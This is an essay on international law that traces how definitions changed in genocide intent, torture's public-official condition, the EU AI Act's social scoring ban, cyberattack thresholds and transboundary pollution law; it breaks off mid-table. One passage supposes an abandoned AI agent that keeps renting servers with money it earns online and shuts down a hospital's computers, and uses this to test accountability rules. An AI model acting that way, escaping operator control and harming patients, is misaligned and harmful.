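In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Marko Milanovic finds that the judges kept both parts of the strict test, the "fully conclusive" standard and the requirement that genocidal intent be the only reasonable inference. But they clarified that genocidal intent need not be the only intent. An army can intend both to expel a people and to destroy part of it. In *The Only Reasonable Inference*, Klamberg (2026) says a court has to ask both whether the evidence supports another explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocide.

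The factors relevant to intent in the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) include discriminatory laws, hate speech, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the settling of other communities where Rohingya villages had stood. Lemkin would have recognized several of these. None of them is genocide by itself, but together they helped establish the purpose of the killing.

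The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations of human rights. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for the forces' conduct, so the genocide claim should fail. They also accused the majority of keeping the old test in name while undermining it in practice. Milanovic sees some truth in this, since the Court weighed the evidence much more flexibly than in the Bosnian and Croatian cases, but he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany, in their paper *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), object that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this won't necessarily strengthen the Convention.

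Governments were watching the case because, like the delegates in 1948, they worried that the definition could be applied to them. Martin notes that shortly before the judgment, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, warned the Court not to lower the threshold, arguing that others could later use a weaker standard against the United States and its allies.

The ruling also tests Moses's 2022 prediction that Myanmar would probably succeed in presenting the expulsion of the Rohingya as a security measure. Myanmar argued that it had been fighting an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The Court accepted that those attacks had happened but found many features of the operations inconsistent with counter-insurgency. Moses would have been right if two of the nine judges in the majority had voted the other way.

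## When does a prohibition require a state as the wrongdoer?

The Genocide Convention covers private individuals, although a government organised the Holocaust. The UN's 1984 Convention against Torture is more restrictive. Article 1 defines torture as intentionally causing someone severe physical or mental pain for purposes such as getting a confession, punishing, intimidating or discriminating. A public official, or someone else acting in an official capacity, must inflict the pain, instigate it, or consent or acquiesce to it. A gang that burns a shopkeeper with cigarettes until he pays for protection commits torture under the Convention only if an official was involved or let it happen.

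The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, which roughly means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them unfairly because of the rating. The European Commission's 2021 draft banned it only for public authorities and those acting on their behalf. The version adopted in 2024 also covers companies, even though the best-known wrongdoer was a state.

### How officials entered the definition of torture

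The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) both forbid torture without mentioning who inflicts it. In 1967 army officers seized power in Greece, and their security police tortured political prisoners. Amnesty International began a worldwide campaign against torture in 1972. The next year Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected government and tortured thousands of detainees.

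The UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on torture in December 1975. *Obscured by "Willful Blindness"* (Bauer, 2021) describes it as a response to Amnesty's campaign, which concentrated on repressive regimes. The Declaration's definition covered only acts "inflicted by or at the instigation of a public official". Two years later the Assembly asked for a treaty based on the Declaration's principles, and Sweden's first draft repeated the definition almost exactly.

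The timing suggests that the definition narrowed, since a condition missing from the 1948 and 1966 texts appeared in 1975, when attention was on police and soldiers. But the older texts are weak evidence that governments meant to cover private torture. The Covenant is a set of promises by governments, so in 1966 most lawyers would probably have assumed that it concerned officials. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant concluded only later, by 1982, that governments must also try to prevent torture by private people.

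The United States gave different reasons for the condition, recorded in the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Question of the human rights of all persons* (1978), a summary of governments' comments on the Swedish draft. It wanted to keep the public official in the definition so that more states would accept the treaty, because some feared that international criminal law would intrude on domestic matters. It also thought a treaty was unnecessary where no official was involved, since national police and courts would very probably catch and punish the torturer.

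The fear of intrusion was reasonable because states that joined the treaty would have to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory, even for acts committed abroad. Without the requirement of state involvement, a government might have had to try a visiting foreigner for what he did to his wife in his own country.

France argued that the treaty should define torture by the nature of the act, whoever committed it and for whatever reason. Switzerland, which was more worried about how the draft separated torture from other cruel treatment, warned that any definition can limit the concept it defines. Herman Burgers and Hans Danelius, the two diplomats who wrote the standard history of the drafting, say France had little support. Bauer shows that it had somewhat more than they suggest, because the working group's report mentions other delegates who wanted to cover private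 torturers.

In 1979 the delegates compromised by adding the words "consent or acquiescence". The United States had proposed these words so that officials would have a clear duty to prevent torture. Its proposal included a separate article making it an offence for an official to ignore torture that he knew or should have known about, and could have stopped. That article is not in the final text, and the working group recorded no reason for leaving it out.

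The American explanation mentions neither Greece nor Chile. On this evidence, the state-centred form of human rights law and governments' wish to protect their own criminal jurisdiction explain the condition better than those cases do. Amnesty's campaigns probably made the condition easier to accept, because it excluded none of the prisoners Amnesty was campaigning for.

The Inter-American torture convention of 1985 weakly supports this reading. It came from a region where state torture was recent and widespread, including in Chile, and its definition of torture does not mention officials. But a separate article on who is guilty of the crime does mention them.

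### Torture at home

The American argument depended on a prediction that national authorities would deal with private torturers. In a 1994 article on domestic violence as torture, the law professor Rhonda Copelon pointed out that this prediction is false where a country has no law against such violence or barely enforces it. Hilary Charlesworth and Christine Chinkin had argued in *The Gender of Jus Cogens* (1993) that the definition reflects a division between public and private life that favours men. The definition protects prisoners from their interrogators, but much of the worst violence against women happens at home.

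Copelon's criticism is more damaging because Copelon accepts the drafters' purpose. They wanted international law to apply where national law would fail, and they used an official's involvement as a sign of that failure. This worked well for Greece and Chile, where the people who should have investigated the torture were on the same side as the torturers. But it misses cases such as a man beating his wife for years while the police treat it as a family matter, where national law fails even though no official takes part in the violence. The official's involvement was therefore partly incidental even on the drafters' account, and entirely incidental on France's.

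Some lawyers have read other features of torture in prison into the definition. Burgers and Danelius thought the listed purposes, such as obtaining a confession, all had at least a remote connection with the interests of the state. Bauer replies that gangs and violent husbands also punish, coerce and intimidate. Others require the victim to be in detention or otherwise under the torturer's control, a condition that appears nowhere in the treaty. This looks more like narrowing than the requirement that an official be involved, because governments never negotiated it into the text. Readers seem to have taken it from their picture of a typical victim.

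### How the condition loosened

The second paragraph of Article 1, reprinted in REDRESS's *Practice Note 1* (2021), leaves unaffected any treaty or national law with "provisions of wider application". The drafters thus made it harder to claim that conduct outside their definition was not torture under any law.

Criminal courts still borrowed the narrow definition at first. In *Akayesu*, the tribunal for Rwanda held that torture required an official's involvement, as an extract on the Case Matrix Network website shows. The same judges read the definition of genocide broadly. The appeal judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) took a similar approach to torture in *Furundžija*. The accused was a member of the armed forces and hadn't disputed the Convention's definition, so the judges had little reason to ask whether a private person could commit the crime.

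The ICTY changed its position in *The Prosecutor v. Dragoljub Kunarac, Radomir Kovac and Zoran Vukovic* (2001), which concerned crimes by Bosnian Serb soldiers against Muslim women and girls in the town of Foča. The judges held that customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, does not require an official's involvement when a court tries an individual for torture outside the framework of the Convention. The appeal judges agreed and reaffirmed the point in a later case, *Kvočka*, according to IRMCT's *Public official*, an entry in the tribunals' case-law database. The entry also quotes the passage in which they account for *Furundžija* partly by noting that the Convention defines torture only for its own purposes.

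The court in *Kunarac* therefore left the Convention's condition unchanged but declined to apply it to another body of law. This was easier for a court that tried individuals, because it did not have to decide what a government had promised.

The Convention's requirement of state involvement loosened through a broader reading of the word "acquiescence". *Rape as a Form of Torture* (Gaer, 2013) recounts how Copelon and her law clinic pressed UN bodies to recognise private violence against women as torture where the state fails to prevent it. The Committee Against Torture, ten independent experts elected by the treaty's members, took this approach in *General Comment No. 2* (2008). Under the comment, officials acquiesce if they know, or have reasonable grounds to believe, that private people are committing torture and fail to exercise due diligence to prevent, investigate, prosecute and punish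 it. The Committee reasoned that a state's inaction lets torturers go unpunished, which amounts to a kind of permission. It had already applied the principle to rape, domestic violence, female genital mutilation and trafficking.

The comment has affected real cases. In 2010 the Committee ruled that Sweden could not deport a Congolese mother and daughter, because sexual violence was widespread in the Democratic Republic of Congo and its authorities were not exercising due diligence to prevent it. Two years later it told Greece to do more about domestic violence and trafficking. Campaigners against torture in Greece forty years earlier had in mind torture by the security police in their cells.

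The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar position in *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009). A man had beaten, stabbed and threatened his wife and her mother for years, and prosecutors kept dropping cases when the women withdrew their complaints. He eventually shot the mother dead. The Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life, the ban on torture and ill-treatment, and the ban on discrimination. *Opuz* is weaker evidence of loosening than it may seem, because the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture without defining it, so there was no public-official condition for the judges to loosen.

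The UN definition still requires an official's involvement, and not everyone accepts the Committee's reading of that requirement. In deportation cases, American courts ask whether officials in the person's home country would be "willfully blind" to the torture. According to Bauer, courts often find that officials who make even a half-hearted or plainly inadequate effort are not willfully blind, because they are doing something. Between 2014 and 2018, American immigration judges granted only about 5% of the claims under the Convention that they decided on the merits. That figure includes claims about torture by officials, but Bauer calls the state-responsibility requirement a major obstacle.

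### Scoring citizens

In 2014 China announced a Social Credit System that would rate every citizen's behaviour. Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, writes that it explicitly inspired the EU's ban on social scoring. When Thierry Breton, then EU internal market commissioner, explained the ban in 2023, he gave the example of China using social scoring to control individuals. The Chinese system was far from fully working, so the ban's paradigm case was based partly on news coverage.

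The Commission's draft of April 2021 matched that picture. It banned scoring "by public authorities or on their behalf" and "over a certain period of time". China's example or a wish to spare European companies would explain the first phrase equally well.

The EU's data protection regulators objected within two months. EDPB-EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) pointed out that private companies, especially social media and cloud providers, also process vast amounts of personal data and can use it to score people. The regulators asked for a ban on all social scoring. They warned that the limits on the draft's prohibitions, including the restriction to public authorities, could make those prohibitions meaningless in practice.

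The Council, which represents the member states' governments, accepted the extension to private organisations in November 2022, and the European Parliament did so in spring 2023. Genicot reports that legislators debated social scoring relatively little and that the extension was their only major change to the prohibition.

The ban has applied since February 2025. That month the Commission published guidelines, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* describes as non-binding. According to FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, they confirm that the ban covers both sectors, and it still applies when one organisation produces a score and another uses it. But several conditions remain:

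- The system must evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
- The score must lead, or be capable of leading, to unfavourable treatment.
- That treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

These conditions leave most commercial scoring legal. A bank can use relevant financial data to assess whether someone is likely to repay a loan, though it must follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems. But Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* cites an example that the guidelines call unacceptable, in which an insurer uses people's spending and other financial information to decide whether they can have life insurance.

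The phrase "over a certain period of time" also remained, although the regulators had criticised both it and the limit to public authorities. The phrase fits a government that watches its citizens for years, but the ban may not cover a landlord's system that rejects a tenant after one unfair rating, using data from a single context. Under the guidelines, however, regulators should consider all the circumstances so that the rule is not easy to evade.

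Most of the examples of banned practices that FPF repeats from the guidelines still involve tax offices, welfare agencies or other public bodies. If regulators looked only for cases like those, the old limit could return in practice, but FPF had found no announced enforcement of the ban against anyone.

### Why only one condition lasted

An older European law shows that a scandal about a state's conduct can lead to a rule that also covers private actors. In 1970 France's health ministry designed GAMIN, a system that used medical certificates and facts such as the parents' occupations to identify children at risk of disability. It was more likely to label children from poor families, and it drew strong criticism. Genicot thinks this controversy played a decisive part in a 1978 law against judging people's behaviour solely by automated processing. The law covered any "administrative or private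 decision", and it inspired later EU rules.

When the Commission proposed a ban limited to public authorities, European data protection law had already covered companies too for decades, and the regulators who objected enforced that law. An EU regulation can also bind a company directly. The drafters of the torture treaty worked in the opposite tradition, where states make promises to each other and each state deals with its own criminals. France was asking them to change that tradition, unlike the EU's regulators, who wanted legislators to follow the one they already had.

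The consequences of giving up the limit also differed. Banks and insurers could keep most of their scoring systems under the wider ban, while governments negotiating the torture treaty thought a wider definition would make them lose control over domestic criminal law.

Raising an objection early did not guarantee its success. Copelon, Charlesworth and Chinkin published their criticism after states had adopted the torture treaty, but France had raised the main objection in 1978, while the text could still be changed. In the EU, the same joint opinion objected that the draft's ban on live biometric identification in public places, such as facial recognition, covered only law enforcement, even though private security firms could pose the same threat. The adopted ban still covers only law enforcement, perhaps because data protection law already restricts private use.

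### Companies and agents without an operator

Because the waterworks ban applied only to states, it would not cover a company that caused the same disaster. National law might punish the company, just as the United States expected national law to punish private torturers. But a government that depends on the company for revenue or military technology may be reluctant to prosecute.

One remedy, France's, is to ban the act without specifying who commits it. This works well for companies, which have directors, bank accounts and addresses, but less well for an AI agent that nobody is clearly operating. Suppose someone releases an agent and abandons it, and it keeps renting servers with money it earns online. A year later it shuts down a hospital's computers. A rule that covers everyone could be applied to whoever released the agent, if the rule makes releasing it an offence and investigators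 can find that person.

The AI Act leaves it partly unclear who can breach its prohibitions, which apply to placing a banned system on the market, putting it into service or using it. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* notes that article 5 does not use the Act's defined terms "provider" and "deployer", so it is uncertain whether the bans apply only to them. A broad reading could include somebody who put an agent into service without selling it under their own name, but there would still have to be a person or organisation to hold responsible.

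The Committee Against Torture's due diligence standard could offer another way to cover the abandoned agent, because it depends on what a government knew and did. If the country where the servers stood had reasonable grounds to believe that the agent was attacking hospitals, its government would have to try to stop the agent, whoever had started it. But the agent might finish its attack within an hour, before any government noticed. And if courts applied the duty as American immigration courts apply acquiescence, a government could satisfy it by sending the server company a single email.

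## Why do the rules on cyberattacks look for physical damage?

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn. Ethnic Russians rioted, and hackers flooded Estonian websites with so much traffic that banks, news organisations and government departments went offline. In *Responding to Cyber Attacks*, a 2021 interview with the Center on National Security, the American law professor Michael Schmitt recalled that Estonians already did everything online, from collecting pensions to paying for parking. The hackers shut down much of the country without physically destroying anything. In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

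The incident in Estonia led a group of experts to restate the law on cyber warfare. They defined an attack as an operation that could be expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. That definition fits Stuxnet but seems to leave out Estonia. If first incidents narrow definitions, the definition should have fit Estonia.

### Force, armed attack and attack

International law has three similar terms with different consequences. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter (1945) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. A state that is the victim of force may not always respond with force, because article 51 allows self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua* (1986), a case about American support for Nicaraguan rebels, the ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. The United States thinks any unlawful use of force justifies self-defence,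 a position that Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, call an outlier.

The word "attack" on its own belongs to the law on how armies fight once a war has begun, whoever started it. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A soldier who fires at the enemy to defend his own village is therefore making an attack. Attacks can be legal, but armies may aim them only at military targets. They must also take precautions, such as checking what the target is, and call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Most of these rules don't apply to an operation that falls short of an attack, though commanders must still take "constant care" to spare civilians.

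Counting more cyber operations as armed attacks therefore gives states more occasions to use force in peacetime. Once a war has started, though, a broad definition of "attack" gives civilians more protection.

### What the experts decided

The events of 2007 caught government lawyers unprepared. Estonia had recently joined NATO, and nobody was sure whether it could ask its allies to defend it. Jensen (2018), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, describes the Tallinn Manual project as partly a response to these events. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Tallinn, hosted the project, and Schmitt directed it. The project's experts began in 2009 and published the first Tallinn Manual in 2013. In 2017 they replaced it with the *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, which added the law that applies in peacetime. CCDCOE's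 *Tallinn Manual* page stresses that the book represents only the experts' views, not those of NATO or any state, but many governments have since drawn on it.

Under the experts' test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as force. They took the phrase from *Nicaragua*, where the ICJ had used it to identify armed attacks, and they applied it to armed attacks too, with a higher threshold.

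Physical damage isn't strictly necessary under this test. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ treated arming and training guerrillas as a use of force, although a state that does this fires no weapon itself. For operations that neither hurt people nor break things, the experts listed factors that governments would probably consider. These include how severe, immediate, direct and measurable the effects are, how deeply the operation intruded into the target's systems, and how far the military and the state were involved. Severity is the only factor that can decide the matter by itself. Schmitt and Pakkam think other countries would be unlikely to treat a temporary denial of service as a use of force, but might treat an operation that crippled a national economy as one.

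The manual's test for an attack in wartime is closer to the waterworks ban. An operation is an attack if its planners could reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Since the test is about expectations, an operation that fails can still be an attack. Deaths are enough even if nothing breaks, so the scrambled dosing records that killed 60 patients could qualify. According to an article in Just Security, an online law journal, the experts "struggled mightily" with cases where nobody is hurt. Some required physical effects, while others thought it was enough for the target to stop working.

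### Damage came before Estonia and Stuxnet

The attacks on Estonia caused no physical damage, so they cannot have narrowed the definition to it. Stuxnet did cause physical damage, but it came after the rules already looked for it. Article 49 had used the word "violence" since 1977, and lawyers had conventionally taken this to mean violent consequences. The test for force is also older than either incident. According to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, the Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to extend "force" beyond armed force, and Schmitt had published an early version of the experts' factors in a 1998–99 article.

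Stuxnet could still have made it easier to believe that a serious cyberattack is one that breaks something. But governments that insist on physical damage give other reasons. Israel, for instance, argues that the requirement has been accepted law for as long as "attack" has been a legal term.

Schauer and Zeckhauser observed that a law will very rarely fail the people whose stories prompted it. Estonia is an exception, though its government does not seem to object. In 2021 it gave as an example of a use of force an operation against critical infrastructure that results in "serious damage, injury or death". Other operations might also qualify, but it is striking that Estonia chose an example that doesn't cover what happened to it. CCDCOE found that, as of 2022, no state that had suffered a non-destructive operation against its critical infrastructure had called it a use of force.

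The 2007 incident did narrow the subject the experts worked on. Schmitt says he and his colleagues knew that most hostile cyber operations fall well below the level of war. They started with war anyway because Estonia was fresh in their minds, as were the cyber operations that accompanied Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia. Daniel Bethlehem, then the British Foreign Office's legal adviser, warned Schmitt that lawyers who had only a manual on war would interpret lesser incidents as war. The second manual was partly a response to his warning. This fits Charlesworth's complaint that crises narrow the agenda of international lawyers, and it shows that an incident can do this without narrowing any definition.

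Ordinary war is the paradigm case for all three terms. In 2012, Harold Koh, an American official, said that a cyberattack is a use of force if it does the kind of physical damage that a bomb or missile would. Officials who apply this test compare each new case with a familiar example, much as Smith's mock jurors did with burglary. But this example comes from centuries of war rather than a single incident.

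Whether physical damage is incidental to the definition of "attack" depends on the definition's purpose. If the purpose is to protect civilians, damage was a good sign of harm in 1977, when an army could hardly stop a power station without breaking some of it, but it is a less reliable sign now. Israel argues that armies have always jammed radios and spread propaganda without anyone calling these attacks, so the rule excluded some non-physical harm from the beginning. This argument is fair for propaganda but less convincing for switching off a hospital network, which nobody could have done from abroad in 1977.

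### Three operations

Suppose one state's army carries out three operations against another state. The first erases a social security database, and pensions stop for weeks. The second locks a railway's signalling computers for three months, but the trains stop safely and nothing breaks. The third changes a few blood types a week in hospital records, and over a year some patients die after transfusions.

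| Operation | Use of force? | Armed attack? | Attack, if the states are at war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiped database | Possible if the economic effects are very serious | Unlikely | Disputed |
| Stopped railway | Disputed | Disputed, and harder to establish | Disputed |
| Corrupted medical records | Possible, depending on the number of deaths | Possible if very many die | Yes, if the planners should have expected deaths |

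The operation against the database would be a use of force only on a broad reading of the term. Norway thinks sabotage of a country's banking system may qualify if it causes widespread economic effects, and the Netherlands and Denmark don't rule this out. Weeks of late pensions probably wouldn't cause effects on that scale. France goes further and accepts that an operation against a nation's economy could in some circumstances be an armed attack. But the Netherlands points out that there is no international consensus on whether an operation that causes no deaths or physical damage can be an armed attack.

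In wartime, the answer depends on how one reads "attack" and "object". *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, works through a similar case. An army aims data-wiping malware at a power grid that supplies two data centres, one serving the military and the other holding social security records. If the army expects the malware to start fires in the buildings, everyone agrees that this is an attack. If it expects the malware only to delete data, lawyers who take the restrictive view say this is not an attack, so the army doesn't have to weigh the loss of the social security records against its military gain. On the expansive view, the army must weigh that loss, and it also may not use malware that spreads uncontrollably through civilian and military data alike.

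The expansive view also makes the enemy's military data itself a lawful target. If an army could get the same advantage by deleting that data or by destroying the data centre, it might therefore have to choose deletion, because deletion endangers civilians less.

Ireland would consider calling the railway operation a use of force, since it thinks a significant impairment of critical infrastructure may be enough. Italy calls the question controversial. Israel looks for physical damage, injury or death, but says there may be room to reconsider other operations as practice develops. Schmitt and Pakkam mention a proposal by the legal scholars Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó to treat an operation as an armed attack if it keeps a state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period, the damage is hard to reverse, and a state or organised armed group is responsible. Three months without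 trains might meet the first condition, but the second is doubtful if engineers can reinstall the software.

In wartime, too, the method of repair can matter more than the harm. Some lawyers who require physical damage make an exception when the victim has to replace physical components. They would call the operation an attack if the railway had to buy new computers, but not if it only had to reinstall its software, even though passengers would be stranded for three months in both cases.

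The corrupted medical records are difficult to classify, even though the deaths make them look like the easiest case. CCDCOE's *Self defence* explains that only operations that seriously injure or kill a number of people, or cause significant damage, would undoubtedly be armed attacks. Here the deaths come one at a time, with no obvious day of attack, and the hospital might blame clerical errors for months. The effects are neither immediate nor easy to measure, and the victim state would have to persuade its allies to count the deaths together.

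If the states are already at war, even a strict reading of "attack" should cover the operation, because the army's planners could hardly claim they didn't expect wrong blood types to kill anyone. A separate rule requires armies to respect and protect medical services. Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, writes that discussions so far have recognised that such special rules extend to the data these services rely on. The operation would therefore probably be illegal even if every mistake were discovered before a transfusion. No equivalent rule covers railways in general.

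### Does lost function count?

Biggio and Kastelic found that 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025. Of the 24 that mention "attack", six lean towards requiring physical harm, 12 accept some form of lost function as enough, and six are undecided or don't elaborate. The 12 are a majority of the 18 states that have taken a side, but most of the world's states have said nothing on the question.

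Israel has the clearest restrictive position. It holds that loss of function alone isn't enough to make a cyber operation an attack, but that it can count if it leads to physical damage. Cutting the electricity at a military airfield, for example, is an attack if the planners expect an aircraft to crash as a result. Denmark likewise looks for effects similar to those of a conventional attack.

France openly disagrees with the Tallinn experts. In 2019 it said that an operation is an attack if the targeted system can no longer provide its service, even temporarily, as long as the other side has to act to restore it. That would cover the railway. But France excludes flooding a propaganda website with traffic, which it compares to jamming a radio station. Costa Rica counts ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until someone pays, as an attack. Slovenia and Colombia both referred to loss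 of function in positions published in 2025, and Biggio and Kastelic place them on the expansive side.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, takes a similar view to France's. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* quotes the ICRC's position that an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack, whatever the method. The main argument for this view comes from Ireland, which says that if lost function didn't count, an army could shut down a civilian electricity or banking network without having to follow essential rules that protect civilians. This would defeat the purpose of the Geneva Conventions. In the Vienna Convention's terms, Ireland is using the treaty's object and purpose to choose between possible meanings of "violence".

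Some positions are hard to classify. New Zealand counts "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", where "kinetic" means using conventional physical force. CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states that treat loss of function as sufficient even without physical damage. Biggio and Kastelic do not, because they take "equivalent" to mean that the loss must be permanent. A government could presumably sign a treaty with similarly ambiguous wording and decide later how to interpret it.

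### Is data an object?

The law protects civilian objects from attack, so it matters whether a database counts as an object or only the server that holds it does. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* reports that most of the Tallinn experts said data is not an object, because an object is something visible and tangible. Mačák, in *Military Objectives 2.0*, argues against this "emerging orthodoxy" and would include computer data. Only 11 states have addressed the question. By Biggio and Kastelic's count, seven treat data as an object, two do not, and two want more study.

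Both answers have drawbacks. *Changing Notion Of Object And Targeting Data* describes the tangible-objects rule as underinclusive, since so much of civilian life depends on data, but warns that treating data as an object could make lawful cyber espionage unlawful. States can avoid the second problem by specifying which acts against data count as attacks. Germany counts harmful effects on stored information as an attack but excludes merely copying it, and Costa Rica makes the same distinction. The ICRC limits its argument to essential civilian data, such as medical files, tax records and election lists.

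Two more attempts at agreement are under way. Zhou, an ICRC legal adviser, reports that the ICRC and four states published a draft document in April 2026 on how the law of war applies to digital operations, and aimed to finish it by the end of the year. The UN's new permanent forum on digital security held its first substantive session in July. The ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), a statement to that session, urged states to focus on operations that cause non-physical damage, and asked them to consider whether increasingly autonomous digital weapons need further limits.

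The experts are also revising their own work. In 2021 Schmitt described the next Tallinn Manual as a five-year project. Lawfare's biography of Marko Milanovic, one of the manual's editors, lists the project as "ongoing".

### The case for requiring damage

The best argument for a physical test is that it limits escalation. If a cyber operation counts as an armed attack, the victim state may respond with missiles, provided that force is necessary and proportionate, and may ask its allies to join in. Finland has said that whether purely economic harm can amount to an armed attack needs more thought, and that any answer should respect the UN Charter's purpose of preventing armed conflict from escalating. In 2007 the United States and other NATO members were already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. If the law had clearly treated the disruption of Estonia's websites as an armed attack, they might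 have faced a request to use force against Russia, on uncertain evidence about who was responsible.

This argument supports a demanding threshold for armed attacks and, to some extent, for uses of force. It doesn't support a narrow meaning of "attack" in wartime, when the fighting has already started and a wider meaning mainly restrains the people fighting. However, according to the Just Security article, a cyber operation that qualifies as an attack is enough to begin an international armed conflict. If so, a wider definition could put two countries legally at war over a locked railway. States could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for when a war begins.

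The other argument is that physical damage is easier to prove. Israel says it is a factual question that experts can assess on "objective and technical grounds", whereas lost function may depend on how the victim chooses to respond. In 2008, for example, the Georgians shut down their own banking system to protect it from hostile operations, so it would be hard to say how much of the disruption the attackers caused. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) also notes that the consequences of a cyber operation are particularly hard to measure.

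Many losses of function are easy to verify. If a cyberattack stops trains for three months, passengers can see that no train has come, and engineers can examine the signalling computers as readily as a broken pump. Physical harm can be harder to prove than lost function. If an attacker changes medical records and patients die after transfusions, they suffer worse harm than the stranded passengers, but their families may never learn that anyone changed the records.

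## How did the law on cross-border pollution move from one smelter to the climate?

The law on pollution between countries began with fumes from a single metal smelter in Canada, which drifted onto farms and forests in the United States. Three arbitrators ruled on the case in 1941. In 2025, the International Court of Justice applied the rule that grew out of their decision to greenhouse gases, which every country emits. The rule has lost most of the features of its first case, but some of them still matter when a victim asks for compensation.

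### The smelter at Trail

The smelter stood in a gorge at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from Washington State. It processed lead and zinc ores, and by 1930 it was releasing around 10,000 tons of sulphur a month. The sulphur dioxide damaged crops and trees down the Columbia River valley. J. H. Stroh, an American farmer, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes had done damage, and paid some farmers. The American government took up the matter in 1927, and in 1935 the two countries signed a treaty in which Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let a tribunal decide the rest.

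Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case* (1941) reprints the tribunal's two decisions. In 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000 for damage to land and timber between 1932 and 1937. In 1941 it ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory. This rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

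Several facts made this case easier than most:

- **One source.** The only other large smelter in the area, on the American side, had closed in 1921.
- **A short path.** Both governments had installed instruments along the valley, which showed the gas thinning out with distance from Trail.
- **A comparison.** Crop yields outside the affected area helped the tribunal to estimate what the damaged farms would have grown.
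- **Accepted responsibility.** A private company ran the smelter, but Canada had agreed in the treaty to answer for the damage.

Even so, American experts mostly blamed the fumes for the sick trees, while Canadian experts blamed insects, disease, drought, logging and fires. Both sides thought surface winds carried the gas. But instruments many miles apart often detected it at nearly the same time, so the tribunal concluded that the gas travelled in higher air currents and mixed downwards, often as the morning sun warmed the ground.

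The tribunal refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, calling such losses "too indirect, remote, and uncertain". But it accepted rough estimates where it was sure the fumes had done some harm. Even in this founding case, some of the harm had several causes. The tribunal could not separate the effect of the fumes on the growth of new trees from the effects of fires and logging, yet it took this loss into account to some extent.

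### Where the conditions came from

The words "by fumes" plainly come from the incident. The 1935 treaty mentioned only a complaint about fumes. When the United States added that slag from the smelter was polluting the river, Canada replied that the treaty didn't cover slag. The tribunal found no evidence of damage from slag and did not decide whether the treaty covered it.

The tribunal took the two conditions about seriousness and evidence from disputes between American states, as the treaty allowed, because it knew of no international decision on air or water pollution. In *Missouri v. Illinois* (1906), a sewage case, the US Supreme Court had said it would intervene only in a matter of "serious magnitude". In *New York v. New Jersey* (1921), also about sewage, it had required clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court was wary of controlling one state's conduct at the request of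 another, and the arbitrators thought the same caution suited two countries. A claim that the facts of the smelter case produced these conditions would therefore fail the requirement about the record.

The tribunal did not require pollution to come from one source. As with the imaginary waterworks ruling, a decision that one plant's fumes are unlawful does not make the combined fumes of many plants lawful. But the conditions the tribunal borrowed are much harder to meet when the pollution comes from many plants.

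### Many chimneys

Suppose 20 equal smelters in ten countries had together caused the $78,000 of damage. Each smelter's share would be $3,900, and each government could say that its own part was not serious. Instruments would detect the gas but not which smelter it came from. Closing any one smelter would barely help the crops, so each government could also say that closing one of its own would make no difference. This is *diffuse harm*, meaning harm spread in small shares over many people, sources or occasions.

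By the 1970s, Scandinavian scientists were blaming acid rain for the loss of fish from their lakes, and tracing it partly to sulphur from power stations and factories in other countries. Governments responded with a separate treaty, the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. It defines long-range pollution as pollution that has travelled so far that people generally cannot distinguish the contributions of individual sources. That difficulty would have defeated a claim like the one over Trail, but the drafters made it part of the definition. They also added a footnote stating that the Convention contains no rule on state liability for damage. Later agreements under the Convention required cuts in emissions, including a 30% cut in sulphur agreed in 1985, without requiring anyone to prove whose sulphur had killed the fish in a particular lake or to pay for the loss.

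Meanwhile, the general rule was changing:

| Text | What it concerns | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Trail Smelter award, 1941 | Serious, clearly proved injury by fumes | Another state's territory |
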